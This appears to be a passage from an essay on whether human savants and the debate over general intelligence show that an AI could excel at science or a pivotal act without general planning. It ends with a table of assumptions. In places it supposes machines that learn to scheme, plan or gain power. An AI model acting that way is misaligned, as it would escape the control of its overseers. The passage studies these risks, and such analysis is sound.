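Chess programs surpassed humans without general planning. This supports the hope that a machine could be brilliant at one task and poor at general planning, but a chess program can practise on exact copies of its task. No person has had the level of ability that Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act needs, and nobody knows whether a mind could reach it with a savant's mixture of abilities. For example, the correlation between intelligence and chess skill was weaker among ranked players than among unranked ones, but it would be rash to extend that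 trend to superhuman ability in a science.

Finally, developers can easily connect two programs in a way that people can't connect two brains. EVR's parents could give him a home, and Erdős's friends could manage his money, but neither man could acquire somebody else's ability to plan. If a theorem prover is brilliant at proofs but can't plan, a developer can use a general language model to choose which theorems it should prove. The combined system would be less narrow than the prover, even though the prover itself would be unchanged.

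This is a strong reason not to rely on a machine's narrowness for safety. Schneider worries that separate AI services from different companies could organise themselves into larger systems that nobody understands, and that existing alignment techniques would not work on those systems. Whether or not that happens, somebody could pay an engineer to combine the services. Drexler's proposal also depends on engineers being able to combine many specialised services, though he expects people to keep control of the result.

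Copying a machine has a smaller effect. If one copy has a 10% chance of making a workable plan, twenty copies have an 88% chance of producing at least one, provided their failures are independent. But copies of the same model will often make the same mistake, and a person or program has to pick out the good plan. Copying therefore helps most with tasks like formal proofs, where a computer can check the answer.

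### Human generality as evidence

Some alignment researchers think that savants are a distraction from a much more important fact about people, which is that their intelligence is general. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Evolution selected human brains for other things, and the result happened to work on both.

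The essay argues that the best evidence about minds capable of original science comes from humans, the only minds known to have done it for centuries, and humans can also plan wars and found companies. It allows that somebody could in principle build a narrow system that does one hard science as well as a smart human does, but predicts that developers will find a general reasoner first, for the same reason that evolution did. Its argument is therefore compatible with treating savants as evidence that such a narrow system is possible, and its disagreement with optimists is about which kind of system will come first.

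Evolution selected human ancestors for coping with many kinds of problems, which may be what made their methods general. A model trained on text on all sorts of subjects, and then on many kinds of tasks, shares this feature, while a prover trained only on proofs does not. By Bartha's standard, the argument therefore has more force against the general models that companies are building than against machines like AlphaProof.

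The human evidence also comes from a single species. Evolution has produced a very large number of species, and only one does astrophysics. Any species that wonders why it can do science must already be able to, so humans would observe their own generality whether it was a likely result of evolution or a fluke.

Yudkowsky has said that if people were fully general, they would be as good at programming as they are at running. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in 2023, arguing that evolution gave people a fairly general way of learning and biased it towards skills that helped them survive. What people become good at, he argued, then depends largely on what they learn from. He compares this way of learning to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its inventors made it for language, but it can learn to recognise images or process sound with almost no changes.

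Pope also distinguishes between an already trained system encountering something new and a fresh system training on something new. A child who grows up to be an astrophysicist is an example of the second, because the child's brain spends some twenty years learning mathematics and physics rather than simply applying what the child's ancestors knew about hunting.

People can learn almost any profession, but learning one doesn't teach them the others. This makes human generality easier to reconcile with the research on experts, who rarely get better at tasks unlike the ones they practise. If machines are similar, one training method could produce many different specialists, none of them general. Developers already use much the same methods to train systems for chess, mathematical proofs and conversation.

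People, however, keep their ability to learn, so an astrophysicist who needs to understand politics can start reading about it, while a theorem prover's developers can stop its training and leave it as it is. A fixed system may be fine for proofs, but a pivotal act would involve many surprises, and a machine that could learn whatever it needed to deal with them would be general in the way that worries Yudkowsky. Pope doesn't think uneven abilities guarantee safety either, since he expects that an AI could be dangerous while still being worse than people at some tasks.

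Goldfeder and colleagues more firmly reject the idea that human intelligence is general. They say people are good only at the kinds of tasks that mattered for their existence, and feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

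Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is certainly true. A panel of ten switches, for example, can be set in 1,024 ways, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to each setting. Nearly all of these rules are so irregular that a person could learn them only by memorising the answer for every setting.

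But almost nobody needs to learn rules like that. Physics, engineering and politics have regularities that people can discover, and a pivotal act would depend on those regularities. The human mind can be hopeless at most conceivable problems and still be general enough for science and conquest. So the limits that Goldfeder and colleagues describe don't show that a mind could be capable of science without conquest, or the reverse.

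Goldfeder and colleagues give a separate reason to expect specialised machines. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should be able to outperform one that spreads its effort over many. That is plausible if the tasks have little in common. If they share methods, learning one also helps with the others, and the general system loses less. At the mathematical olympiad, general models caught up with the specialised prover within a year. In any case, the machine that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend wouldn't be a poor planner, because it would quickly learn to outdo people at anything important, and they suggest that it should plan using an internal model of the world.

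Some alignment researchers think that general intelligence is all or nothing. They compare it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough time and memory. They argue that inventing a new field of mathematics means building and using unfamiliar concepts, and that a machine that can do that has everything it needs to learn to scheme.

One critic answered that technical ability and deceit can be separate, because mathematicians score higher on average than other people on tests of autistic traits. This is poor evidence, since a difference in averages doesn't show that anyone is unable to deceive people, let alone unable to plan. Another critic made the better point that general-purpose computers have been Turing-complete for decades, yet adding planning programs to them did not suddenly make them good at everything. A machine can represent any problem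 without being able to solve it in a reasonable time.

### What each finding needs

The table lists the main human findings, what each would imply about machines, and what has to be true for the implication to hold.

| Human finding | Claim it supports about machines | Assumption needed to carry it over |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 | A machine that is brilliant at one demanding task will probably plan well too | Whatever links abilities in people also links them in training. This is plausible for general models, but not for a machine trained on one task |
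| Some savants have outstanding rule-based skills but depend on others in daily life | A machine can do a well-defined task superbly without general planning | The skill needs little planning because of the task itself, and not because of something peculiar to human brains |
| Christopher learns languages easily but fails at rules unlike those of real languages | A fairly broad skill can develop without equally good general problem-solving | Training would find methods as specialised as his, and the machine's task would stay within their reach |
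| Some patients with frontal injuries do well on tests but can't organise several open-ended tasks | Planning can fail while other abilities remain | Developers could remove or leave out planning without harming the useful skill, and nobody would put it back |
| People with known frontal damage from early childhood did not develop an outstanding skill | A brilliant skill may need planning in order to develop | The absence is not just due to the small number of cases, and a machine would need to organise its own training as people do |
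| Training in chess, music or memory rarely improves unrelated abilities | Training on one task will not by itself produce general planning | Training a machine is more like practice in an adult or child than like the evolution of the brain |
| Eminent scientists are mostly strong even in their weaker abilities | A machine that does original science will have few serious weaknesses | Research itself requires the other abilities, and the pattern doesn't come from how people enter and succeed in scientific careers |
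| People learn sciences for which evolution never selected them | A machine able to do original science will also be able to learn to plan and gain power | The machine trains on a similar variety of problems, or can go on learning outside its field |
| Specialists contributed to the atomic bomb without knowing its purpose | A narrow machine can contribute to a very large project | People keep doing the planning, and nobody connects the machine to a program that can do it instead |
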